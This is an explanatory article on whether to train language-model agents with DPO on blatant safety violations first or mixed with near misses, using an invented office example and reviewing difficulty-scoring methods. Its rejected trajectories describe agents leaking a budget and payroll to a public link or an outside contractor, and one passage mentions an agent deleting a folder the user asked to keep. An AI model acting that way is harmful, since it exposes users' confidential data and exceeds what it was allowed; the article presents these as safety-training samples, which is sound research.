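# Training agents on obvious safety violations first and subtle ones later

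## The training setup and the question of order

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to open files, query databases, send email or run code. Developers train such agents for safety partly by pairing a record of an agent doing a task unsafely with a record of the same task done safely, then shifting the model toward the safe one. Some unsafe records show a violation that anybody would recognize on sight, while in others the agent does nearly everything right and slips once. A developer who has both kinds must decide whether to train on the flagrant cases first and the subtle ones later, or to mix them throughout training.

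### Trajectories and pairs

An agent trajectory is the full record of a model's steps on a task: its reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. The model writes the reasoning and the tool calls, but the environment supplies the tool outputs. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) masks those outputs so that training changes only the probability of text the model wrote.

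Safety training for chat models mostly teaches them to decline harmful requests. Agents can also act unsafely on legitimate requests. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives the example of a user with an almost full disk who asks the agent to free as much space as possible. The agent should help rather than refuse, and should infer that the user wants to keep the important files.

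In an example with the same structure, an employee asks an office agent to share a budget with the finance team. The finance mailing list includes an outside contractor, who should not see the budget. Here are one safe trajectory and three unsafe ones.

| Trajectory | What the agent does | Who wrongly gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Checks the list, notices the contractor, asks the employee before sending | Nobody |
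| Rejected A | Posts the budget and the payroll on a public link | Anyone with the link, to both files |
| Rejected B | Sends the budget to the list without checking it | The contractor, to the budget |
| Rejected C | Checks the list, notices the contractor, sends anyway with a warning in the email | The contractor, to the budget |

A is a *blatant violation*, meaning a rejected trajectory whose unsafe act is plain from that act alone. C is a *near miss*, meaning a rejected trajectory that is mostly correct and fails in one small or context-dependent step. B falls between them. Sending a file to a mailing list is ordinary, and only this list's membership makes it unsafe, but the agent also skipped the check that would have revealed this.

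B and C do the same harm, because the contractor receives the budget either way and the warning in C's email does not undo that. So how hard a violation is to recognise is separate from how much damage it does, even though A happens to be both the easiest to spot and the most damaging.

A *preference pair* consists of two responses or trajectories for the same task, one marked chosen (safe) and one marked rejected (unsafe). The corrected trajectory can be the chosen half of three pairs, one each with A, B and C. Developers can also build pairs from scored trajectories, as Plaut did. Plaut ran 27 language models on each of 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a benchmark in which another language model simulates the tools, collecting 3,888 trajectories. Evaluator models scored each trajectory for safety from 0 to 3. For the safety training set, Plaut paired trajectories from the same task whenever their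 safety scores differed by at least 2.

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds pairs by rollback instead. Its agents do household tasks in a simulator. When a run breaks a safety rule, a critic model identifies the step responsible and writes brief feedback. The simulator goes back to that step, and the agent uses the feedback to propose a different action. Lee and colleagues then delete the feedback and keep the original and new actions as a pair. Both actions follow exactly the same history, so the pair differs only in what the agent does next.

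The two constructions can produce very different results. On IS-Bench, a benchmark of household hazards, Lee and colleagues report that the untrained agent finished 3.1% of tasks both successfully and safely. Training on pairs of whole trajectories reduced that to zero, even when the two trajectories were matched for task success. Training on same-step pairs raised it to 28.1%. They explain the gap by noting that two independent runs differ in dozens of ways unrelated to safety, so the model gets little indication of which difference matters. The budget example has the same problem. C differs from the corrected trajectory only at the end, whereas A may share almost no steps with it. Comparing early training on A with early training on C therefore also compares pairs that differ in many steps with pairs that differ in few, unless the pairs are built carefully.

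A same-step pair is not necessarily a near miss, though. Some violations in *SafeBranch* are apparent from a single proposed action, such as reaching for an electric outlet with wet hands. Others show up only in the outcome of the whole run, such as a sink left running after the task is done. Rollback produces the same form of pair for both kinds of violation.

### How the model learns from a pair

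*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is training that raises the probability of the chosen item relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler substitute for the usual two-stage procedure, in which developers first fit a separate reward model to human preferences and then train the language model against it by reinforcement learning. DPO needs only a fixed set of pairs and one loss function. Written for trajectories, the loss is

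$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,\tau^{+},\,\tau^{-})\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^{+}\mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^{-}\mid x)}\right)\right]
$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the task, which includes the user's instruction and the descriptions of the available tools.
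- $\tau^{+}$ is the chosen trajectory and $\tau^{-}$ the rejected one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of all pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The expression $\pi_\theta(\tau^{+}\mid x)$ is the probability that this model would write the agent's part of the chosen trajectory when given the task.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, the copy of the model against which DPO measures change. It is usually the model as it stood before DPO began.
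- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the trained model may move from the reference model. A lower value allows more movement, and 0.1 is a common default.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The expression inside the large round brackets is the *implicit margin*, which is how much more the trained model favours the chosen item over the rejected one than the reference model does, scaled by $\beta$. Before the first update the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss on every pair is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the corrected trajectory by 4 and lowers that of trajectory A by 6, with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin becomes $0.1 \times (4 + 6) = 1$ and the loss on that pair falls to about 0.31.

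The log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of the log-probabilities of the steps that the agent wrote. If C and the corrected trajectory begin with identical steps, those steps contribute the same amount to both terms of the margin and cancel out, leaving only the last decision, whether to send or to ask. Little cancels when A is compared with the corrected trajectory.

This formula has no term for harm, so a pair with a mild leak counts as much as a pair with a catastrophic one. It also has no term for order, since the loss is an average over the data set and is the same in any order. Order can matter only because training adjusts the parameters after each small batch of pairs instead of computing the whole average at once. What the model learns from C therefore depends on the parameters that earlier batches produced. The strength of each adjustment also varies with the pair's current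 margin. Standard DPO draws its batches at random.

### Easy first, or everything at once

A *curriculum* orders training examples from easy to hard. In the budget example, the agent would train first on pairs with A, then on pairs with B, and last on pairs with C. A real data set holds thousands of pairs, so the developer also needs a numerical difficulty score to sort them by. In *mixed training*, any batch can contain pairs of any difficulty, so A, B and C may appear together at any point.

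Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) introduced the word "curriculum" to machine learning in *Curriculum Learning*, drawing on earlier work on small language networks and on the practice of training animals in small steps. Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023) combined curriculum learning with direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, within months of DPO's publication. Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) also combined the two in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, using several ranked answers per prompt. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) applied the combination to image generators.

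The original definition is stricter than the way many people now use the term. Bengio and colleagues describe training as a series of distributions over examples,

$$
Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z),
$$

where $P(z)$ is the full target distribution, $\lambda$ runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and $W_\lambda(z)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 on the example $z$. Easy examples carry most of the weight at first. No example's weight may ever fall, the variety of the examples must grow, and by the end every weight equals 1. So a curriculum in this sense finishes as mixed training. The agent would see A, then A and B, then all three, and the two options would differ only in the early part of the run.

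Several DPO versions drop the 2009 definition's requirement that easy examples stay in the training set. Xu and colleagues steadily lower the share of easy pairs until only hard pairs remain at the end of one pass through the data. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, split their sorted pairs into three buckets and train on one bucket after another. An agent trained this way would not see A again after moving on to C, so it might forget what it learned from A. The 2009 definition avoids this problem by keeping the easy examples, so results for one kind of curriculum may not hold for the other.

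The case for easy-to-hard order rests on the clarity of the early signal. Any two reviewers will agree that A is worse than the corrected trajectory, but they may well disagree about C, since the agent did notice the contractor and warn people. Labels on near misses are therefore likely to contain more mistakes. A model that has already learned from A that it matters who can open a file might also learn more from C, where that is the only issue. Some evidence suggests that models learn well from clear pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divides a general chat data set into three parts by the gap between the two responses' quality scores and trains with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The pairs with wide gaps gave better chat performance and faster convergence. Xu and colleagues likewise got their best single-source result from the most unequal pairs, which matched GPT-4 answers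 against those of the much weaker InstructGPT, and suggest that these pairs had the fewest wrong labels. Both results help with choosing which pairs to use, but they don't show that a model should see the clear ones first.

Bengio and colleagues did test order, on a much smaller problem. They trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network did best when it spent the first half of its training time on these regular shapes. A network trained on both sets of shapes together from the start, which is effectively mixed training, ended with a significantly higher error.

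Supporters of mixed training can answer that an agent should practise on the mistakes it actually makes. Hardly any current model, asked to share a budget with the finance team, would put the payroll on a public link. If the model already gives A almost no chance, it will learn little from the pair with A, yet a curriculum devotes its opening phase to such pairs. By contrast, Plaut found that all 19 open-weight models he tested typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering the information they needed, which is the mistake in B. Early training on A might also teach the model a crude rule, such as "avoid public links", that fits every blatant pair but does nothing to prevent B or C. Including pairs with C in the same batches would show straight away that the rule is insufficient.

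Even the founding paper of curriculum learning is compatible with this view. Bengio and colleagues grant that difficult examples can in principle be more informative than easy ones, and that some examples are too easy to improve the current model much. They suggest that a learner would do best with examples near the limit of what it can already do. For an office agent that never posts payroll publicly, B may be closer to that limit than A.

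### What evidence there is

A search in October 2026 found no published experiment that trains agents on the same safety trajectories in both orders and compares the results, though the search was narrow and could have missed one. Kumar and colleagues call their work the first systematic study of curricula for safety training with DPO, but their preference pairs compare single chat responses, without tool use or multiple steps.

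The argument about agents therefore has to draw on indirect sources. The mathematics of the DPO loss describes a single update exactly but supports much weaker conclusions about the result of a long training run. Experiments on general preference data, such as those in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), compare training schedules on models of up to 70 billion parameters and mainly measure answer quality. Kumar and colleagues measure safety, but in chat. Work on agents that learn to complete tasks covers the multi-step setting, but difficulty there usually means how hard the task is, not how subtle the violation is. Agent safety methods such as *SafeBranch* use the right kind of data but were designed to answer other questions.

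Two further results come close to testing an obvious-to-subtle order. Plaut varied the order of objectives in agent safety training. He trained agents first on safety and then on helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gain survived the second stage. This gives some reason to think that early lessons can last in agents, at least when the later ones concern something else. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning in simulated control tasks, varied difficulty instead, training agents on progressively denser hazards with the data budget split equally across the levels. This curriculum improved performance in a walking task and a humanoid task. It helped every algorithm but one in a reaching task, and in a navigation task it was no better than training directly on the hardest level.

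## How the difficulty of an unsafe trajectory is measured

Designers of a simulated control task can set its difficulty directly by adding hazards, but developers working with recorded agent trajectories must compute a difficulty score for every pair before they can train from blatant violations to near misses. Researchers have based this score on a judge's ratings, the outcomes of further runs, the model in training or the task itself. Most of them worked with chat responses, so applying their scores to unsafe trajectories involves some guesswork.

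### Ratings from a judge

The simplest score is the difference between two ratings. If a human or a language model rates the chosen item $s^{+}$ and the rejected item $s^{-}$, the gap is

$$
M = s^{+} - s^{-},
$$

and a large gap marks an easy pair. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* uses this score because it needs no extra computation. UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of chat prompts with several rated answers each, already contains the ratings. In about half of its pairs the two ratings differ by less than 1.0, so modest rating errors can reshuffle a large part of the order. Trajectories rarely come with ratings, and a developer would have to pay a judge to read each one in full.

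In the budget example, suppose a judge rates safety from 0 to 3 and gives 3 to the corrected trajectory, 0 to A, 1 to B and 2 to C. These numbers, like all those below for the budget example, are invented. The gaps between the corrected trajectory and A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, so the order from easy to hard is A, B, C. Plaut's minimum gap of 2 would exclude the pair with C from the training set.

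Pattnaik and colleagues use ranks instead of raw gaps. Each of their prompts has four answers, ranked from $R_1$ (best) to $R_4$ (worst) by ratings from GPT-4 or human annotators. The best answer is always the chosen one. The pair $(R_1, R_4)$ counts as easy, $(R_1, R_3)$ as medium and $(R_1, R_2)$ as hard, so every prompt contributes one pair to each level.

Kumar and colleagues object that these ranks can't be compared across prompts. Suppose a second office task also has one safe trajectory and three unsafe ones, but all three are only narrowly unsafe. The worst of them still forms an "easy" pair and goes into the first phase with A, although it may be harder to recognise as unsafe than B. Raw gaps avoid this problem only if the judge applies the same standard to every task.

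A rating also depends on what the judge was asked to rate. The corrected trajectory ends with a question to the employee and the budget still unsent, so a judge of overall quality might prefer B, which finishes the job. For a safety curriculum, the judge has to score safety separately from helpfulness.

### Outcomes of further runs

A developer can also let the agent carry on from a given point and see how things turn out. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, do this for agents that learn household and web tasks of many steps. They cut each expert trajectory into action groups, which are runs of consecutive steps that ideally serve one subtask. For every expert group, a reference agent starts from the same history and produces a rival group of the same length. The reference agent then finishes the task $M$ times from the end of each group, and the average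 final reward becomes the value of the group:

$$
\hat r(G) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} R\big(\tau^{(j)}\big), \qquad \Delta R = \hat r(G^{+}) - \hat r(G^{-}).
$$

Here $G^{+}$ is the expert group, $G^{-}$ is the rival group, $\tau^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th completed trajectory and $R$ is its final reward. A pair with a large $\Delta R$ is easy. Each pair requires $2M$ continuations, and the developer needs an environment that can return to the middle of a task.

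The score is noisy when it comes from few continuations. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $M$ is 5, and both groups lead to success half the time. The standard error is then about 0.22 for each average and about 0.32 for their difference. A pair with a true gap of 0.1 could well look easier than a pair with a true gap of 0.4. Gao, Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem for single steps. They score groups partly because a trajectory contains fewer groups than steps, so each group can have more continuations within the same budget.

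Their reward measures task success, which is the wrong quantity for the budget example. C succeeds by delivering the file, while the corrected trajectory stops to ask, so $\Delta R$ could be zero or negative. A developer could instead set $R$ to 1 if nobody gains improper access and to 0 otherwise. But no continuation can recall a file that has already been sent, so all three rejected trajectories would score 0, the corrected one would score close to 1, and the three pairs would tie. Grading the reward by the amount of harm would separate A from B and C, but B and C would still tie.

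The rollout gap also depends on where one group ends and the next begins. If a group ends after B has skipped the check but before it sends the file, some continuations may still look at the list, which shrinks the gap. The gap measures how much an act changes the outcome, including how often the agent recovers from it, but not whether a reader would notice the fault.

### Scores that depend on the model

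The same pair can be easy for one model and hard for another. Kumar and colleagues build this into their score. Before any safety training, they give the model the prompt and sample one response $\hat y$. A sentence encoder, a small network that turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions, then processes that response, the chosen response $y^{+}$ and the rejected response $y^{-}$. Their margin is

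$$
m = \cos\big(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^{+}}\big) - \cos\big(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^{-}}\big),
$$

where $e$ stands for the vector of each text and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A large positive margin means that the model already behaves much like the safe response, so the pair counts as easy. The cost is one generated response and three passes through a small encoder, and the result puts all prompts on a single scale.

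Suppose that the office agent, left to itself, sends the budget to the list without checking. Its trajectory might have a cosine of 0.70 with the corrected trajectory, 0.30 with A, 0.92 with B and 0.75 with C. The margins are

$$
m_A = 0.70 - 0.30 = 0.40, \qquad m_B = 0.70 - 0.92 = -0.22, \qquad m_C = 0.70 - 0.75 = -0.05.
$$

The order is now A, C, B. The three pairs share one corrected trajectory, so the 0.70 is the same for all of them and the order depends only on how closely the agent's behaviour resembles each unsafe trajectory. B comes last because it is the mistake this agent makes.

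One sampled response is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. Kumar and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.7, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the office agent happened to check the list in the sampled run, its similarity to C would rise and the order could return to A, B, C.

The margin has a further property that matters for near misses. The encoder's vectors have length 1, so the margin equals the dot product of $e_{\hat y}$ with the difference between the other two vectors, and

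$$
|m| \le \lVert e_{y^{+}} - e_{y^{-}} \rVert .
$$

If the cosine between the corrected trajectory and C is 0.98, the right-hand side is 0.2, so the margin for that pair lies between −0.2 and 0.2 whatever the agent does. Near misses that share most of their text with the corrected trajectory therefore have margins near zero. For a model that often acts unsafely, many other pairs have margins well below zero, so these near misses fall in the middle of the curriculum, though the developer may have wanted them at the end.

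Other model-dependent scores use probabilities in place of text similarity. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a chat data set in half, train a model with DPO on one half and compute the DPO loss on the pairs it has not seen:

$$
\mathrm{VL} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\hat\theta}(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\hat\theta}(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right).
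$$

Here $\pi_{\hat\theta}$ is the model trained on the other half. A high validation loss means the pair is hard. The procedure repeats the split three times and averages the three losses for each pair. This requires training six additional models before the real training begins.

Validation loss is their cheaper substitute for the *learned step*, the point in training after which the model separates a held-out pair and goes on separating it:

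$$
\mathrm{LS} = \min\{\,t_0 : \text{implicit margin at step } t > \delta \ \text{ for all } t > t_0\,\}, \qquad \delta = 0.4 .
$$

A late learned step marks a hard pair. Finding it requires testing the model on every pair after every update.

The expression in large brackets in the validation loss is the implicit margin, so for a single trained model, the loss and the margin rank pairs by difficulty in the same order. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the margin itself as the score. The margin is zero for every pair before training, so the developer has to compute it with a model that has already had some preference training. *Less is More* (2025) limits the computation this requires by training that model on only 2,000 randomly selected pairs.

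Pattnaik and colleagues also test a score that needs no additional training. They use the difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives to the two answers:

$$
\Delta_{\text{ref}} = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x).
$$

This difference shows which trajectory the model already assigns a higher probability. It also depends heavily on length, because each additional token lowers a trajectory's total probability. Unless the developer corrects for length, a short unsafe trajectory can look more probable than a long careful one just because it is shorter.

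### Complexity of the task

Some tasks are difficult whichever two responses the pair contains. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* scores the prompt separately from the gap between the answers. The reference model writes ten responses to each prompt. A fixed external language model $p$ then computes the perplexity of each response, which measures how unexpected the text is to that model:

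$$
\mathrm{PPL}\big(y^{(i)}\mid x\big) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\log p\big(y^{(i)}_t \mid x, y^{(i)}_{<t}\big)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{PC}(x) = \mathrm{StdDev}_i\ \mathrm{PPL}\big(y^{(i)}\mid x\big).
$$

$L_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and PC stands for prompt complexity. A prompt counts as complex when its ten responses vary widely in perplexity. For 500 prompts, the score had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the average complexity rating of three human annotators. That is respectable, but the score may also rate simple prompts as complex when they allow many kinds of answer, such as a request for a poem.

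Prompt complexity had almost no correlation with the judged gap (0.12 on UltraFeedback and 0.08 on OpenAssistant, a data set with human ratings). A pair can therefore combine a hard task with an obvious violation, or an easy task with a subtle one. In the budget example, the three pairs share a task, so their complexity scores are identical and cannot be used to order them. The score can only help decide whether the budget task comes before or after other tasks. Measuring complexity for an agent would also take more compute, because each of the ten responses would be a complete run with tools.

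Gao, Sun and colleagues use a simpler measure, the number of steps in the action group. They sort groups into three classes by length and three by $\Delta R$, which gives a grid of nine cells, and they start training on short groups with large reward gaps. Length is easy to compute, but it can be misleading for near misses. If a developer cuts the pair with C down to the final decision, whether to send or to ask, the group has one step and falls into the easiest length class.

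### Do the scores agree?

Here are the scores for the budget example side by side, with the same invented numbers.

| Score | A | B | C | Order from easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged safety gap | 3 | 2 | 1 | A, B, C |
| Rollout gap, with leak or no leak as the outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | All tied |
| Embedding margin | 0.40 | −0.22 | −0.05 | A, C, B |
| Complexity of the task | Same | Same | Same | All tied |

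Measurements on real data show a similar disagreement, and the scores that agree well come from closely related calculations. Gao, Li and colleagues found correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 between average learned step and average validation loss in each of four models. Both scores are functions of the implicit margin in a DPO-trained model, so close agreement was likely. They also found, more informatively, that models of 2 to 9 billion parameters learned 300 test pairs in much the same order, even with different random seeds and training subsets. *Less is More* likewise reports that implicit margins from different models correlate highly. So something about a pair makes it hard for many models, at least in general chat data.

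Implicit margins correlate only weakly with judges' ratings. *Less is More* found minimal correlation between implicit margins and the margins of an external reward model, a network that other developers had trained to score answers, on all four data sets it examined. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compared the implicit margins of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the rating gaps in UltraFeedback and found correlations of about 0.3. Even when the training loss included the true rating gaps, the correlation reached only about 0.34. A correlation of 0.3 means that one score accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in the other. A curriculum ordered by a judge's ratings would therefore show many pairs at quite different times than one ordered by the model's own margins.

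Changing the judge seems to matter less than changing the kind of score. When *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* replaced GPT-4's ratings with those of ArmoRM, an open reward model, the chat results stayed within one standard deviation. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* also got similar results from GPT-4o-mini's ratings and from existing reward scores, with length-adjusted win rates of 29.5% and 29.0%. These tests compare the finished models, so they don't show how closely the two judges agreed on individual pairs. Pattnaik and colleagues compared judged ranks with the reference model's log-probabilities, and neither was consistently better.

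None of this establishes which score is right. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the implicit margin may not be a valid guide to the quality of a pair. It supports this with individual examples from a data set about helpfulness, which justify caution but don't show how often the margin is wrong. Gao, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs in an order computed by a 3-billion-parameter model. This helped somewhat, though slightly less than using the larger model's own order, which suggests that difficulty depends partly on the pair and partly on the model being trained.

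### Four meanings of "hard"

The scores disagree partly because "hard" can refer to four different properties of an unsafe trajectory.

| Property | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | High: two files open to anyone | Lower: one file to one outsider | Same as B |
| Visibility of the fault | Plain from the act alone | Visible only to someone who knows the list | Visible in the record, but the warning may seem to excuse it |
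| Likelihood that this agent makes the error | Very low | High | Moderate |
| Reliability of the label | High | High once the reviewer knows the list | Doubtful |

A violation can have high *visibility* and low *severity*, or the reverse. An agent that publishes the office lunch menu after being told to keep it internal commits an obvious violation but does almost no damage. An agent that sends the payroll to a mailing list with an outsider hidden in a nested group does great damage through an act that looks routine. A judge who rates harm would give B and C the same score, while a judge who rates conduct might give C credit for the check. The developer's instructions to the judge therefore determine whether the curriculum is ordered by severity or visibility.

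The embedding margin mostly captures *likelihood*, since it compares the unsafe example with the model's own output. The reference model's log-probabilities also reflect likelihood. A developer with a simulator could measure it more directly by running the agent many times and counting how often each kind of error occurs. How likely an error is need not depend on how visible it is. For example, an agent under pressure to free disk space might regularly make the blatant error of deleting a folder that the user had explicitly asked it to keep. Kumar and colleagues' curriculum runs from errors that the model tends to avoid to errors that it tends to make, so its results are evidence about an obvious-to-subtle order only to the extent that the model's frequent errors are also the subtle ones.

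*Label reliability* is separate from difficulty, because a wrong label makes a pair harmful instead of hard. Kumar and colleagues found many wrong labels in two standard chat data sets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" means the safer of two responses, and a language-model judge classed 82.2% of the chosen responses as unsafe. In HH-RLHF, "rejected" often means less helpful, and 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. When one prompt asked for a senator's home address, the annotators preferred a reply that agreed to help over a refusal. Kumar and colleagues removed such pairs, which left 10,931 of 92,840.

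A mislabelled pair's place in the curriculum depends on the model. A cautious model would refuse to give the address, so its output would resemble the rejected response, the margin would be negative, and the pair would come late in the curriculum. Kumar and colleagues start mainly from models whose built-in refusals other developers had removed. Such a model would comply, so its output would resemble the chosen response, and the faulty pair would look easy and come at the beginning. Sorting by difficulty therefore cannot replace cleaning the labels. Kumar and colleagues cleaned theirs before computing any scores.

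Wrong labels don't fully explain why some pairs are hard, though. Gao, Li and colleagues sorted a chat data set by validation loss and swapped the labels of the hardest 40%, but this did not remove the drop in performance that those pairs caused. The result rules out most of the labels being backwards, but a sizeable minority could still be wrong, because swapping the whole group also spoils every correct label. When they corrected only the labels that ArmoRM judged to be wrong, the length-adjusted win rate rose slightly, from 15.1% to 15.4% for one model and from 18.2% to 19.1% for another. They conclude that many hard pairs are correct but require finer distinctions than a small model can make. The share of bad labels among near misses in agent safety is unknown.

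### What changes with trajectories

None of the scores above records where the first unsafe step falls. A chat response is usually a page or less, and its fault tends to run through the whole text, but a trajectory can contain thirty acceptable steps and one unacceptable one. The first unsafe step comes almost immediately in A and is the last thing the agent does in C. When it comes late, whole-trajectory pairs are harder to learn from because more harmless differences can precede it. Same-step pairs avoid this problem. The critic model in *SafeBranch* already finds the responsible step, so a developer could record its position without extra work.

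The evidence of a fault may also lie many steps earlier, or outside the record altogether. C's fault depends on the contractor's name, which appears in the output of an earlier tool call, so a judge who sees only the final email would miss the fault. B is harder to judge because the agent never opened the list and the contractor appears nowhere in the trajectory. Even a judge who reads all of B would find only an employee's request and a routine email. The judged gaps of 3, 2 and 1 are for a judge who knows who is on the list. Without that knowledge, the gap for B might fall close to 0, and the order would change to A, C, B. To rate trajectories properly, a judge needs access to the state of the environment as well as the transcript.

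Length also distorts any score that adds up log-probabilities. Suppose training shifts every differing token by 0.05 in the right direction and $\beta$ is 0.1. If A and the corrected trajectory differ in 400 tokens, the implicit margin is $0.1 \times 400 \times 0.05 = 2$. If C differs from the corrected trajectory in only 20 tokens, the margin is 0.1. C then looks twenty times harder even though the model learned equally well from each token. *DCRM* (2025) accounts for the amount of difference between chat responses by dividing a normalised reward margin by the distance between them. This distance combines the number of token edits with the difference in probability. A high value indicates that most of the difference between the responses is relevant to the preference. A near miss that branches at the unsafe step could therefore score very well, despite its small judged gap. But *DCRM* measures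 how useful a pair is for training, and a useful pair may be easy or hard.

The embedding margin has the most problems with long records. To compute it for an agent, the developer needs a full run of the task instead of a single reply, and the tool outputs in that run may differ from those in the stored pair. The encoder that Kumar and colleagues use also reads only the first 256 tokens, roughly 200 English words. They expect this limit to have little effect because safety-relevant content usually comes early in a chat response, but they did not try a stronger encoder. In an agent trajectory, the first 256 tokens may cover only the opening plan and part of one tool output. If C and the corrected trajectory are identical over those tokens, the encoder gives them the same vector, and the margin is zero whatever the agent does. Encoding the steps after the two trajectories diverge would avoid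 this, provided the encoder also received enough of the earlier record to show why sending the file was wrong.

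## What the DPO gradient implies about order

The DPO gradient weights each pair by a factor that shrinks as the model learns that pair. Blatant violations therefore contribute less and less to training, even if the developer shuffles the pairs and never computes a difficulty score. This is the main theoretical argument against a curriculum. The argument is exact for a single update, but several features of near misses complicate it.

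### The weight on each pair

Write $\mu$ for the implicit margin of a pair, so that the loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\mu)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $\mu$ is $-\sigma(-\mu)$. The reference model stays the same during an update, so only the trained model's two probabilities vary with the parameters. The chain rule gives

$$
\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\;\underbrace{\sigma(-\mu)}_{w}\;\underbrace{\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau^{+}\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau^{-}\mid x)\Big]}_{g}.
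$$

Each update moves the parameters against the gradient, along $g$, which raises the log-probability of the chosen trajectory relative to the rejected one. The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the pair contributes to the update.

| Implicit margin $\mu$ | −2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $w$ | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.018 |

All margins are 0 before training, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however blatant or subtle its violation. Suppose that later the pair with A (payroll on a public link) has reached a margin of 4, while the pair with C (the budget sent to the contractor with a warning) has reached only 0.2. The pair with C now has about 25 times the weight of the pair with A. In a batch with 16 pairs of each kind, the pairs like C have 96% of the total weight.

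Rafailov and colleagues found that training can collapse without the weight in the DPO gradient. They tried a simpler, unweighted loss that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. A model trained with it to summarise forum posts repeated the word "when" over and over. They attribute this to the loss lowering the probability of rejected responses without limit. The DPO weight shrinks these updates once the model has learned to favour the chosen response in a pair.

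A short calculation shows how quickly an easy pair runs out of things to teach. If the model trains on one pair alone, in very small steps, and $g$ keeps a constant length, the margin after training time $t$ satisfies

$$
\mu + e^{\mu} - 1 = k\,t, \qquad k = \beta^2\lVert g\rVert^2 .
$$

Reaching a margin of 2 takes 8.4 units of $kt$, and reaching 4 takes 57.6. More than four fifths of the time needed to reach 4 is therefore spent widening the margin on a pair the model already separates well. A curriculum with a long opening phase on pairs like A would spend much of that phase the same way.

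The optimizer weakens this effect when a whole phase is easy. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop by default, and many later projects use AdamW. Both divide each parameter's gradient by a running average of its size. If every recent batch held only pairs with small weights, the optimizer would scale the small gradients back up, and the model would keep updating on pairs it had already learned. The weights therefore control each pair's share of an update in mixed training more reliably than they control the pace of an easy phase.

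A high weight also does not always mean a pair is worth learning. If a label is wrong and the model moves against it during training, the margin turns negative and the weight rises towards 1, so mixed training concentrates on labelling mistakes as well as near misses. Length affects the weight too. In the earlier example of a long and a short pair learned equally well per token, the margins of 2 and 0.1 give weights of 0.12 and 0.475, so the shorter pair gets about four times the weight.

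### What a near miss contributes

The direction $g$ is a sum over the tokens that the agent wrote:

$$
g = \sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big(\tau^{+}_t\mid x,\tau^{+}_{<t}\big) - \sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big(\tau^{-}_t\mid x,\tau^{-}_{<t}\big).
$$

Here $\tau_{<t}$ is everything in the trajectory before token $t$, including tool outputs. As in the margin, the terms for the steps that C shares with the corrected trajectory cancel. After the two trajectories split, the terms don't cancel exactly, even where the wording is the same, because the histories differ.

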